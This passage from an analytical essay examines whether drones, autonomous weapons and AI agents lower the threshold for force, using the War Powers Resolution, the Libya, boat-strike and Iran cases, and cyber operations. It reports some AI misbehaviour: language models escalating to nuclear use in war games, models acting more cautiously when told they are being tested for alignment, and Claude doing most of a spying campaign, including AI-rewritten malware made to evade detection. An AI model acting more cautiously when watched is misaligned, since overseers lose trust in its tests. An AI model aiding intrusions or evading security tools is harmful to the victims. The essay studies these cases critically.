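The 60-day limit is the strictest step because it applies even if Congress does nothing. The concurrent resolution lost most of its force in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that such measures have legal effect only if they go to the president for signature or veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president who avoids the 60-day limit can keep fighting with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

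The law does not define "hostilities". Finucane (2025), a former State Department lawyer, quotes the 1973 report of the House committee that drafted the law. The committee replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered the new word somewhat broader. It meant the word to cover confrontations in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting.

In 1975 the State Department gave Congress a narrower definition of hostilities, which required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Hostilities were imminent only if hostile fire seriously threatened the safety of American forces. An attack on people who cannot shoot back is not an exchange of fire, so the definition can exclude drone strikes, even though the department wrote it 26 years before the first American one.

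### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. Barack Obama used cruise missiles, jets and, later, Predator drones but ruled out ground troops.

President Obama's lawyers cited the low risk to Americans in two arguments about the 2011 Libya campaign. In April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on the law, argued that the campaign was not a war in the constitutional sense. Ravert quotes its reasoning that this was not a "prolonged and substantial military engagement" that exposed American personnel to "significant risk". The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 20 May, with the bombing still under way. In June the administration argued that the strikes were not "hostilities" either, because the mission, the danger to American forces and the risk of escalation were all limited.

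A president can use the constitutional argument to start an operation and the argument about hostilities to continue it. Lower risk to a country's own forces can thus weaken legal limits on both initial strikes and long campaigns.

Senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon disagreed with the second argument, but Obama sided with the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh. The House of Representatives refused either to authorise the campaign or to cut off its funding. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten House members. The campaign ended in October, after Gaddafi's death.

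FCNL's *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026), published by a Quaker lobbying group, objects that the constitution's framers let presidents act alone only in defence, with no exception for attacks unlikely to hurt Americans. Under Obama's reading of "hostilities", a president could bomb a foreign army for months without asking Congress, as long as that army could not hit back and the mission stayed limited. This reading also gives presidents a legal reason, in addition to any political one, to prefer weapons that put fewer Americans at risk.

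### Strikes on alleged drug boats

On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. Donald Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 3 November. Shortly before that, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, T. Elliot Gaiser, told lawmakers that the limit did not apply. Lyngaas's *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn't need its approval for military strikes* reports that Gaiser stressed that nobody was attacking American forces in response. Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* cites a senior official as saying that drones carried out most of the strikes, far from the ships carrying American personnel.

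Obama's lawyers had also argued that the risk of escalation was low, which is harder to argue for these strikes. They accompanied a military build-up near Venezuela, and on 3 January 2026 American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Critics also say the administration contradicts itself by claiming that the United States is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels while denying that there are "hostilities". It needs an armed conflict to treat smugglers as enemy fighters, but the 1973 House report makes "hostilities" the broader term, so any armed conflict would involve hostilities. *Reason* adds that if the crews posed no danger to American forces, it is hard to call killing them self-defence. The administration answers that the drugs kill Americans. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report in a law journal,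 finds that independent international lawyers overwhelmingly reject the claim of an armed conflict.

Finucane's argument from past practice is less convincing. The Reagan administration treated clashes with Libya in 1986 and with small boats in the Persian Gulf in 1988 as hostilities. But those were two-sided fights, so they would count as hostilities even under the State Department's narrow definition.

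The War Powers Resolution refers to sending "armed forces" into hostilities, but a drone's crew may be on another continent. In *Future War and the War Powers Resolution*, Jensen warned that the terms "armed forces" and "hostilities" would prove inadequate for regulating drones and cyber weapons. Jensen was criticising the law, but a president's lawyers can use the same gap as a defence.

The strikes continued after the deadline. By 1 December 2026 they had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, 2026). CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026) counted 69 strikes by 20 September. *US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause* (2026) cites a separate tally, also of 249 deaths, which includes 23 people who survived a strike but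 were not rescued. CNN had counted 64 deaths by 1 November 2025, so about three-quarters of the deaths came after the 60-day deadline.

The safety of drones does not seem to be why Trump wanted to attack the boats. The Coast Guard had long stopped such boats and arrested their crews. According to Finucane, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump could have done the same with the first boat but chose to blow it up to send a message. The strikes are therefore additional uses of force, since they replaced arrests rather than riskier attacks. However, the drones' safety clearly did provide a legal argument for continuing the strikes.

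### The 2026 war with Iran

If legal limits fail mainly when a country's troops are safe, they should have held in the war with Iran, where American troops were in danger.

The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. By 8 April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in over 10,000 missions, including 62 by bombers, according to figures from General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported by LatestLY. They used crewed aircraft as well as missiles and drones. A president can therefore fight a very large campaign without exceeding the 60-day limit.

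In the first 40 days, 13 Americans died and 381 were wounded (Army Times, 2026). Iranian attacks on American forces elsewhere in the region killed seven of them, and the other six died when a refuelling aircraft crashed in Iraq. By the end of October, 23 had died, 11 of them from enemy fire, and 865 had been wounded (Frank, 2026, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*). These losses were small for a war of this size, but the two sides were clearly exchanging fire.

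The White House could not plausibly deny that there had been hostilities, so it said that a ceasefire on 7 April had ended them, more than three weeks before the 60 days would have run out. Fighting resumed in July, and Trump sent Congress a new notice. FCNL gives this as an example of the "renewed clock", in which a president treats each round of fighting as a separate conflict with its own 60 days. Even if the clock restarted in mid-July and included the 30-day extension, it would have run out by mid-October. In late November the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, and the United States said it was blockading Iranian ports, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

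During its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, Joe Biden's administration had also argued that American forces acting in defence had not been "introduced" into hostilities, because the enemy had brought the hostilities to them. Presidents can therefore argue that the legal limits do not apply, whether or not anyone is shooting at Americans.

### The votes in Congress

Congress did try to end the war with Iran. The Senate had rejected nine attempts before one passed in June.

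| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Resolution to end the war |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | House | Passed, 215–208 |
| 23 June | Senate | Passed, 50–48 |
| 23 July | House | Passed, 214–208 |
| 23 July | Senate | Rejected |
| 15 September | House | Passed, 220–204 |
| 24 September | Senate | Rejected, 49–50 |
| November | Senate | Rejected |

In June, both chambers of Congress directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities for the first time since 1973, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The White House replied that the resolution had no legal force, that the hostilities were already over, and that the Senate had passed it only because two Republicans were absent. The next day, Trump berated Republican senators at a private lunch and they reversed course, according to *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (Associated Press, 2026).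 The fighting resumed about two weeks later.

The Senate again refused to limit Trump's Iran war powers in July, soon after the House had voted to end the war, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* (2026). A September resolution also failed, with four Republican senators in favor and one Democrat opposed. DeCamp, in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026), notes that another Democrat was absent, but that Vice President JD Vance could have broken a tie. The defeat did not cancel the June resolution, DeCamp adds. The Senate refused again in November, even though Republicans were frustrated with the war after losing seats in the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* (2026).

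None of these votes came close to the two-thirds Congress would need to override a veto. The courts had not stopped the war either. Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*, reports that NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, sued in September to have the war declared unconstitutional. Scott Anderson of the Brookings Institution had told Reuters in June that it was unclear who had the right to sue.

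Congress also controls military spending, and a simple majority in either chamber can refuse a request for money. In June the administration was expected to ask for tens of billions of dollars for the war. But this restraint is weakest for small, cheap campaigns such as the boat strikes, which the ordinary defence budget can probably cover.

### Why lawmakers opposed the war

American deaths are a poor explanation for the changes in the House vote. Four American troops died days before the July vote, according to Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026). Yet the result was almost the same as in June, and only four Republicans supported the resolution both times.

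Voters may also have found the losses hard to follow. The day before that vote, the Pentagon's count of deaths in the Iran war fell to 14, although Trump had just put it at 18 (Fortune, 2026). A spokesman blamed a "temporary data disruption". The Pentagon then listed casualties from 7 July on under "Overseas Operations", a category that now includes more than half of the wounded.

Seven Republicans supported the September resolution, less than 50 days before the midterms. Two of the three new supporters were from Iowa, a closely contested state, and the third was retiring. The Associated Press reported that voters faced high petrol prices because the war had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. The Congressional Budget Office put the war's cost at more than $38 billion by August, but it published that figure on the day of the vote, so it is unlikely to have changed the three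 members' votes. Seth Moulton, the Democrat who pushed the resolution forward, stressed that the war had lasted longer than Trump promised and that the Constitution required Congress to ask hard questions.

These explanations overlap, and three votes are too few to separate them. Legality probably matters to some members, but most voted with their party. The munitions shortage described earlier could restrain a president directly, whatever Congress decides.

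Polls give a clearer sign that a war can become unpopular without many American deaths. In June, when about 14 American service members had died, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only one in four Americans thought the war had been worth its costs. This suggests that other harms, such as higher prices, can also turn the public against a war. But prices rose because Iran could disrupt a major shipping route, and the crew of a smuggling boat has no comparable way to hurt American voters financially.

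Opposition had little visible effect on Trump's decisions. He kept up the strikes and the blockade after the House votes, the June resolution and the midterm losses. The fighting was less intense after April, which might reflect domestic pressure, the negotiations with Iran or dwindling stocks of weapons.

### Wanting to strike and needing permission

A weapon that keeps its users safer can lower the threshold for using force in two ways. It can make leaders more willing to attack, because fewer of their own soldiers will die. It can also remove a legal duty to ask permission, even if the leaders already wanted to attack.

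Suppose the ministers in the earlier example need parliament's approval for any attack that exposes soldiers to enemy fire. They count the delay and the chance of losing the vote as 8 points against such an attack. A commando raid against the militia commander must now be worth at least 15 + 8 = 23 points, while a drone strike must still be worth only 3. Drones lower the threshold by 20 points, 12 because they protect soldiers and 8 because they avoid the vote.

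Parliament can restore those 8 points without endangering troops by requiring approval for any attack that kills people abroad. The threshold for a drone strike then rises to 11. The ministers value killing the commander at 10, so they don't order the strike.

In the Libya and boat-strike cases, lawyers cited the low risk to American forces to avoid asking Congress for permission, but the cases don't show how much force this added. At most, the argument that the strikes weren't "hostilities" accounts for the 185 or so boat-strike deaths after the 60-day deadline, and that assumes Trump would otherwise have stopped. His conduct over Iran suggests he might have found another argument or ignored the law. The law may have mattered more to Obama, whose legal case depended on keeping the Libyan mission limited and Americans out of danger.

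The Iran war also shows that a president can avoid the 60-day limit even when troops are in danger, but he then has to point to a ceasefire or claim that a new conflict has begun. Under the administration's reading of "hostilities", the 60 days never start if the attackers are never in danger, however long the campaign lasts.

### Proposals for oversight of remote weapons

Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, accepts Lin-Greenberg's finding that lower risk makes leaders readier to act and proposes four changes to American law and practice:

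- Authority to use partly autonomous weapons to kill would expire every two years unless Congress renewed it.
- Before using a new remote or AI-enabled weapon, an agency would publish a certification on how it will prevent harm to civilians, and an independent inspector general would review it.
- A named person would have to take each decision to kill with a remote or autonomous weapon, and the government would keep a record of the reasons.
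- The government would have to disclose any use of force against civilian vessels, or against armed groups and other non-state actors at sea, within a fixed time.

Schleusener also wants the military and the CIA held to the same standards, so that a government cannot avoid scrutiny by moving a drone campaign from one to the other. Officers who slow an operation because they are unsure about the danger to civilians should get credit for it.

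Some of the proposals would have affected the boat strikes more than others. Trump announced the first strike himself, with a video, so a duty to disclose would have added little unless it covered the evidence against the victims and the government's legal opinion. He had reportedly ordered that strike, so it was already public who was responsible. Expiring authority would have the strongest effect, because Congress could end a campaign by doing nothing. But Trump claimed to be acting under his own constitutional powers, which do not expire. None of the four proposals defines "hostilities", so they leave open the argument both administrations used. Congress could address this by making the 60-day limit depend on the force used against others, regardless of the danger to Americans.

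Ravert reports the common argument that Congress should not have more control because presidents are better able to act quickly and keep operations secret. A drone crew may have only minutes before a target moves into a crowd, and a public certification could help an enemy learn how a new weapon works. This is a serious objection to any rule that delays individual strikes, but a much weaker one to Schleusener's two-year renewals or a vote after 60 days, because neither would delay an urgent strike. Speed and secrecy also do little to justify a campaign against boats that has lasted 15 months and that the government announces on social media.

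Rules that apply only to remote weapons could also lead governments to put pilots in danger. If a drone strike requires more paperwork than a strike by a crewed jet, a government may send the jet. Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that losing the crew would be more likely to provoke retaliation than losing a drone. A rule covering every lethal attack abroad, whatever the weapon, would avoid giving governments this reason to choose the jet.

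## Whether autonomous weapons would lower the threshold further

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of the drones discussed so far rely on people to do this. Crews fly them remotely, analysts study the video, mechanics maintain the aircraft and commanders approve the strikes. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it needed 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours. Few of these people were in danger, so removing them would hardly change the risk to American forces.

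In the earlier example, ministers put the expected losses and political trouble at 15 for a commando raid and 3 for a drone strike. Even if autonomy removed the remaining 3, the threshold would fall only a quarter as far as it did when drones replaced commandos. Autonomous weapons could have a larger effect if they change something other than the crew's safety, or if they replace people whom drones left in danger.

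| What remote drones left in place | What autonomy could change |
|---|---|
| Crews and video analysts | Each strike needs far fewer of them |
| Mechanics, supplies and bases | Little, unless robots do this work too |
| Commanders and lawyers who approve strikes | They may approve a mission instead of each strike |
| People who watch the killing on screen | Nobody has to watch |
| Soldiers who take and hold ground | Robots could take over some of the danger |
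| Retaliation, civilian deaths and anger abroad | Nothing directly, though a machine's mistakes could add to them |

### The case that they make war easier to choose

Human Rights Watch warned in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* that weapons that spare troops might make it easier to go to war and shift the burden of fighting onto civilians. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that a government that attacks without endangering its soldiers faces less scrutiny at home. Critics therefore expect more wars of aggression against weak opponents and more small clashes between evenly matched ones, some of which could escalate. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues called for a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

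Remote drones already spare the attacker's troops, so the argument about risk to one's own forces adds little where a remote drone could do the job. Other arguments concern autonomy itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, warned of "conflict escalation", a danger that arises once the weapons are in use. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. People could die in that clash, but it would not show that the government's threshold had fallen, because no leader would have chosen it. They also worry that governments unsure how well their new weapons work may look for conflicts in which to test them.

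### More strikes from the same number of people

An air force can attack a worthwhile target only if it has crews and analysts available. Suppose a government knows of 200 targets, with values spread evenly between 3 and 23, but has enough people for only 50 strikes a year. It will attack the 50 most valuable, all worth more than 18. If autonomous weapons let the same people carry out 100 strikes a year, it will attack every target worth more than 13. Its threshold has in effect fallen by 5, although its own people are no safer.

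Staff shortages have limited American drone flights. In 2015 the Air Force planned to cut them from 65 a day to 60 because stress and overwork were causing crews to leave.

In Ukraine, software that steers a drone without constant manual control has made each operator more productive. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that the software raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely because jamming and unskilled flying matter less. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs six or seven drones per hit without the software and one or two with it. Kirichenko (2025) puts the earlier success rate at 30–50%, which would make the gain much smaller.

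A better chance of success could itself make leaders more willing to attack, just as it raised public approval of drone attacks in Lin-Greenberg's survey. This effect does not depend on the safety of soldiers.

Software can also speed up the search for targets. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) notes that the laws of war permit attacks on certain targets but do not require them, which leaves room for restraint. It argues, on theoretical grounds, that systems that produce many targets quickly threaten that restraint.

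Israel's war in Gaza may be an example. Israeli officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts examined each target independently. Israel was already at war, so the case concerns strikes made for weaker reasons, not the decision to start fighting.

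### Watching the killing and taking the blame

Remote crews often see the people they kill. In a survey of 1,084 American drone operators published in 2014, 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Autonomous weapons could spare them this, but the people who suffer are rarely the ones who decide whether to strike. Their distress restrains a government mainly when they quit, refuse or talk to journalists. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, leaked the documents that revealed the 60-day limit on carrying out approved strikes. A campaign that needs fewer people also has fewer witnesses who might disclose such information.

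Some critics think that machines make the public more willing to support killing by reducing the people on the other side to data. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, writes that nobody had tested this claim. Lushenko and colleagues ran an experiment on Americans and Israelis that varied how words or pictures presented a target and whether an operator or a machine made the decision. In their earlier studies, Americans supported drone strikes most when they read nothing about the target's skin colour, location or sex. That fits the idea that people more readily support killing someone they know little about, but those studies did not compare human operators with machines.

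Autonomy seems to reduce the blame operators receive. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone's operator less if the machine had more autonomy. The effect on the threshold depends on where the blame goes, because officials have less to fear from a careless strike if the blame disappears, but more if it passes to the officials who sent the weapon.

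Autonomy probably makes an attack only a little easier to deny. An autonomous drone can fly without a radio link, which leaves defenders no control signal to trace, and its owner could call an attack a malfunction. But wreckage often identifies the manufacturer, and governments could already deny strikes by remotely piloted drones.

### Robots in place of ground troops

Drones cannot take or hold territory, so they did little to protect the soldiers who do. Autonomous weapons that could replace those soldiers might lower the threshold for invasions. Remote drones have so far affected invasions much less than they have affected air strikes.

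Suppose ministers value a neighbouring district at 60 but put the losses from seizing it at 100. If robots did enough of the fighting to halve those losses, the ministers would invade. The threshold would fall by 50, compared with at most 3 for a drone strike on the militia commander.

Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The missions included delivering supplies and evacuating people, both dangerous jobs near the front. Robots have also taken part in assaults. DroneXL (2026) describes an operation near Kharkiv in which Russian troops surrendered to explosive drones and a ground robot without any Ukrainian soldier entering the area.

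Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, so its use of ground robots shows what the machines can do but not whether they make a government more willing to invade. The robots also have not come close to replacing Ukraine's soldiers. An occupying force has to search houses, guard prisoners and deal with residents, and machines are still poorly suited to much of that work. But people can steer ground robots remotely, so governments don't have to wait for full autonomy before using them to reduce the risk to their own troops in an invasion.

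Ground robots could also reduce killing. Obama's rule allowed strikes only when capture was not feasible. If robots could make arrests without endangering troops, a similar rule would forbid many strikes that his allowed.

### When the enemy has them too

A common reply to critics is that opponents will field autonomous weapons as well. The bargaining model shows when this would matter. In the earlier version, state A knew only that B's cost of fighting lay between 0 and 20. If the upper limit is *M* instead, and A's own cost is *c*, A's best demand is 60 + (*M* − *c*)/2 and the chance of war is (1 − *c*/*M*)/2, which depends only on the ratio of *c* to *M*.

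| Who has the new weapons | A's cost of war | Upper limit of B's cost | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 15 | 20 | 12.5% |
| A only | 1.5 | 20 | 46% |
| Both sides | 1.5 | 2 | 12.5% |

In this model, war is no more likely than before if the weapons cut both sides' losses from war to a tenth. The danger comes from an advantage that only one side has.

The result assumes that the weapons leave A's chance of winning at 60% and that both sides know this. Untested weapons could make the outcome harder to predict, and two states that disagree about who would win may find no deal that both accept. The costs also include only what the two governments care about, which may not include all the civilians who would die. Many targets of American strikes, such as the crews of smuggling boats, are unlikely ever to match the weapons used against them.

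Defenders of autonomous weapons can also argue that a government that loses a machine has less to avenge, as Lin-Greenberg found for drones. They can add that politicians still have to decide to use force. That is true of an invasion, but it is less reassuring for machines that patrol a border all year, because ministers may have approved the patrol long before it opens fire.

### What surveys have measured

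Public opposition could make autonomous weapons politically harder to use than remote drones. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (February 2026) reported a poll of 1,976 American adults in which 49% supported research on AI-controlled weapons but not their deployment, and only 21% favoured deployment. The poll also asked about a dispute between the government and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, which may have made respondents more wary. If such opposition added 3 points of political trouble to an autonomous strike, it would cancel everything autonomy could save in the militia commander example.

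People can dislike a weapon and still accept a war in which their government uses it. Peace Research Center Prague notes that polls often find opposition to autonomous weapons, but that Americans' support for them varies with context in experiments. It also warns that many of these experiments involve terrorist targets, which may raise approval.

Isolating the effect of autonomy requires an experiment that compares an autonomous drone with a remotely operated one, since neither puts a crew at risk. Zwald and colleagues made this comparison and asked about support for force, but their main findings concern trust and blame. They found that autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought a system was.

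Research on military decision-makers has also concentrated on trust. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that found that trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, how much they thought was at stake and what information the interface showed. But an officer can trust a targeting system without wanting to use it to start a war. The most useful test would repeat Lin-Greenberg's question about the chemical weapons factory, but offer some officers remotely piloted drones and others autonomous ones. If autonomy raised the share who advised an attack by five percentage points, researchers would need about 1,500 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

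### Language models as advisers in a crisis

Several researchers have let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders in simulated crises. These games offer some evidence of the advice officials might get from a model, but they do not measure how willing real leaders are to use force, because a model has no soldiers to lose and no election to face. McCauley (2026) argues in *Promise or peril?* that AI decision-support tools could change how commanders weigh violence, and so change the threshold for war.

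In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five AI models played the governments of invented countries. All of them escalated early on, and in rare cases they chose violent or even nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games between two nuclear powers. Three models played 21 games totaling 329 turns, choosing each turn from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

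These rates partly reflect the length of the games. A model with a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 56% of 16-turn games. The games also had winners and losers, which may have discouraged concessions. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effects.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of those choices were threats. When asked a crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer each time in only 43% of cases. An official who asks only once may therefore get advice that would change if they asked again.

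Only one of these studies measured how much weight models give to military deaths. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, gave 20 models forecasts for five features of a full-scale war, each either low or high, and asked how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start it.

| Feature changed from low to high | Change in willingness, in standard deviations |
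|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 |
| Military victims | −0.33 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 |

The chance of success affected the models' answers more than three times as much as the number of military deaths did. If models advised governments the same way, weapons that protected soldiers would change their advice only a little, so it would be less subject to the moral hazard that critics fear in leaders. But it would also be less likely to dissuade a leader from a war that would kill many soldiers. The question didn't specify whose soldiers would die, so the models' answers may also reflect enemy deaths.

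The average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when Chupilkin added a sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values. Safety tests could therefore make models look more cautious than they would be when officials consult them.

### Military use and rules in late 2026

Armies already use AI widely to find targets and guide weapons, but they seldom let a machine carry out a whole attack on its own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender and the American targeting system Project Maven among the AI systems in use. Activists say that drones have struck targets independently in a few places but that no military has introduced such drones widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

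The evidence for individual cases is often thin. SOFX describes a Ukrainian test in which drones with no link to an operator reportedly killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck. No camera recorded the strikes, and people inferred the results from drones sent afterwards. SOFX calls it the first publicly acknowledged case of its kind, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* considers it likely that autonomous drones attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. Guidance alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person may have chosen the target before launch. Some Russian designs, however, can also select and strike a target without an operator.

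The United States is moving towards greater use of autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban such weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In a September speech, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December an internal memo had set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines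 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

International talks have produced no binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted to begin negotiating limits on machines that kill without human control, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting. The talks took place under a weapons convention whose 128 member countries can each block a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 21 November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the United States, China and Russia have resisted because they want to keep their options open and preserve their military advantage.

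Even a treaty requiring a person to approve every attack would address only some of the ways these weapons could lower the threshold. People would still do much of the work of choosing targets, and someone would remain responsible for each strike. But a government could still send remotely controlled robots to fight in place of its soldiers, and that could bring the largest reduction in risk to its own forces.

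## Whether AI agents weaken restraint outside the battlefield

People may hesitate to carry out an action because it is dangerous, but also because it takes time, could make them feel guilty, risks exposing them, or requires other people's agreement. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could weaken any of these other deterrents without making anyone safer. If such deterrents restrain governments as fear of losing soldiers does, agents could lower the threshold for actions that never put anyone in danger.

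### Cyber operations before AI agents

A government's hackers usually work from an office in their own country, so they faced almost no physical danger long before anyone gave the work to AI. Governments attack one another's computers often but seldom severely, which suggests that physical danger is not the main restraint on them.

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only about 15% aimed to damage or destroy something, and the rest were spying or limited disruption. Within a year, 89 had drawn a cyber response, and 54 of those were minor, such as defacing a website. An earlier study by Valeriano and others, covering 2000 to 2014, also found no correlation between cyber operations and escalation to a crisis or war, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses.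 The two studies cover mostly the same years, but *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that surveys and simulations have produced similar findings.

The data include only operations that became public. Only 11 of the 272 operations led to even a temporary political concession. This suggests that governments may hold back from destructive attacks because such attacks seldom get them what they want, regardless of what they stand to lose by attacking.

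Valeriano and Jensen argue that states use cyber operations as a substitute for riskier force. They cite the wave of cyberattacks on Turkish banks and government websites after Turkey shot down a Russian jet, but Russia also retaliated in the ways described earlier. The American cyberattack on Iran in June 2019, after Trump called off an airstrike, is a better example.

This record resembles what Lin-Greenberg claims about drones, that they bring more clashes but milder ones. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, conclude that cyber conflict has kept intensifying but has not yet spread beyond cyberspace. They caution that this may not last, because the major cyber powers were seldom close to war with one another in those years. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) similarly argues that hacking can relieve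 pressure or start a conflict, depending on geopolitical conditions.

### What changes when agents do most of the hacking

Skilled hackers are scarce, and agents can do much of their work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence of tasks, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

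People still chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

If people supply only 10 to 20% of the effort, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. Suppose an intelligence service values a foreign ministry's emails at 20 and a railway company's files at 4, and each break-in takes staff time worth 10. The service attacks only the ministry. If AI agents do 85% of the work, each break-in takes staff time worth only 1.5, so the railway is worth attacking too. The threshold falls from 10 to 1.5, although nobody was in danger in either case.

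Newer cases suggest that this way of working has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar methods among state spies, criminals and a hacktivist with stolen access keys. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Detection had previously forced attackers to build new tools, which gave them a reason to use their existing ones sparingly.

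In November 2026 Google reported what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system compared software before and after security updates, worked out which flaw each update had fixed, and attacked computers that still had those flaws. The victims seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not link the attack to any government.

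American officials suspect a government connection in recent break-ins at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. They believe hackers tied to China used Artex, a tool that runs AI agents, and that AI most likely let them carry out several intrusions in quick succession, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026). China has denied such accusations in the past, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

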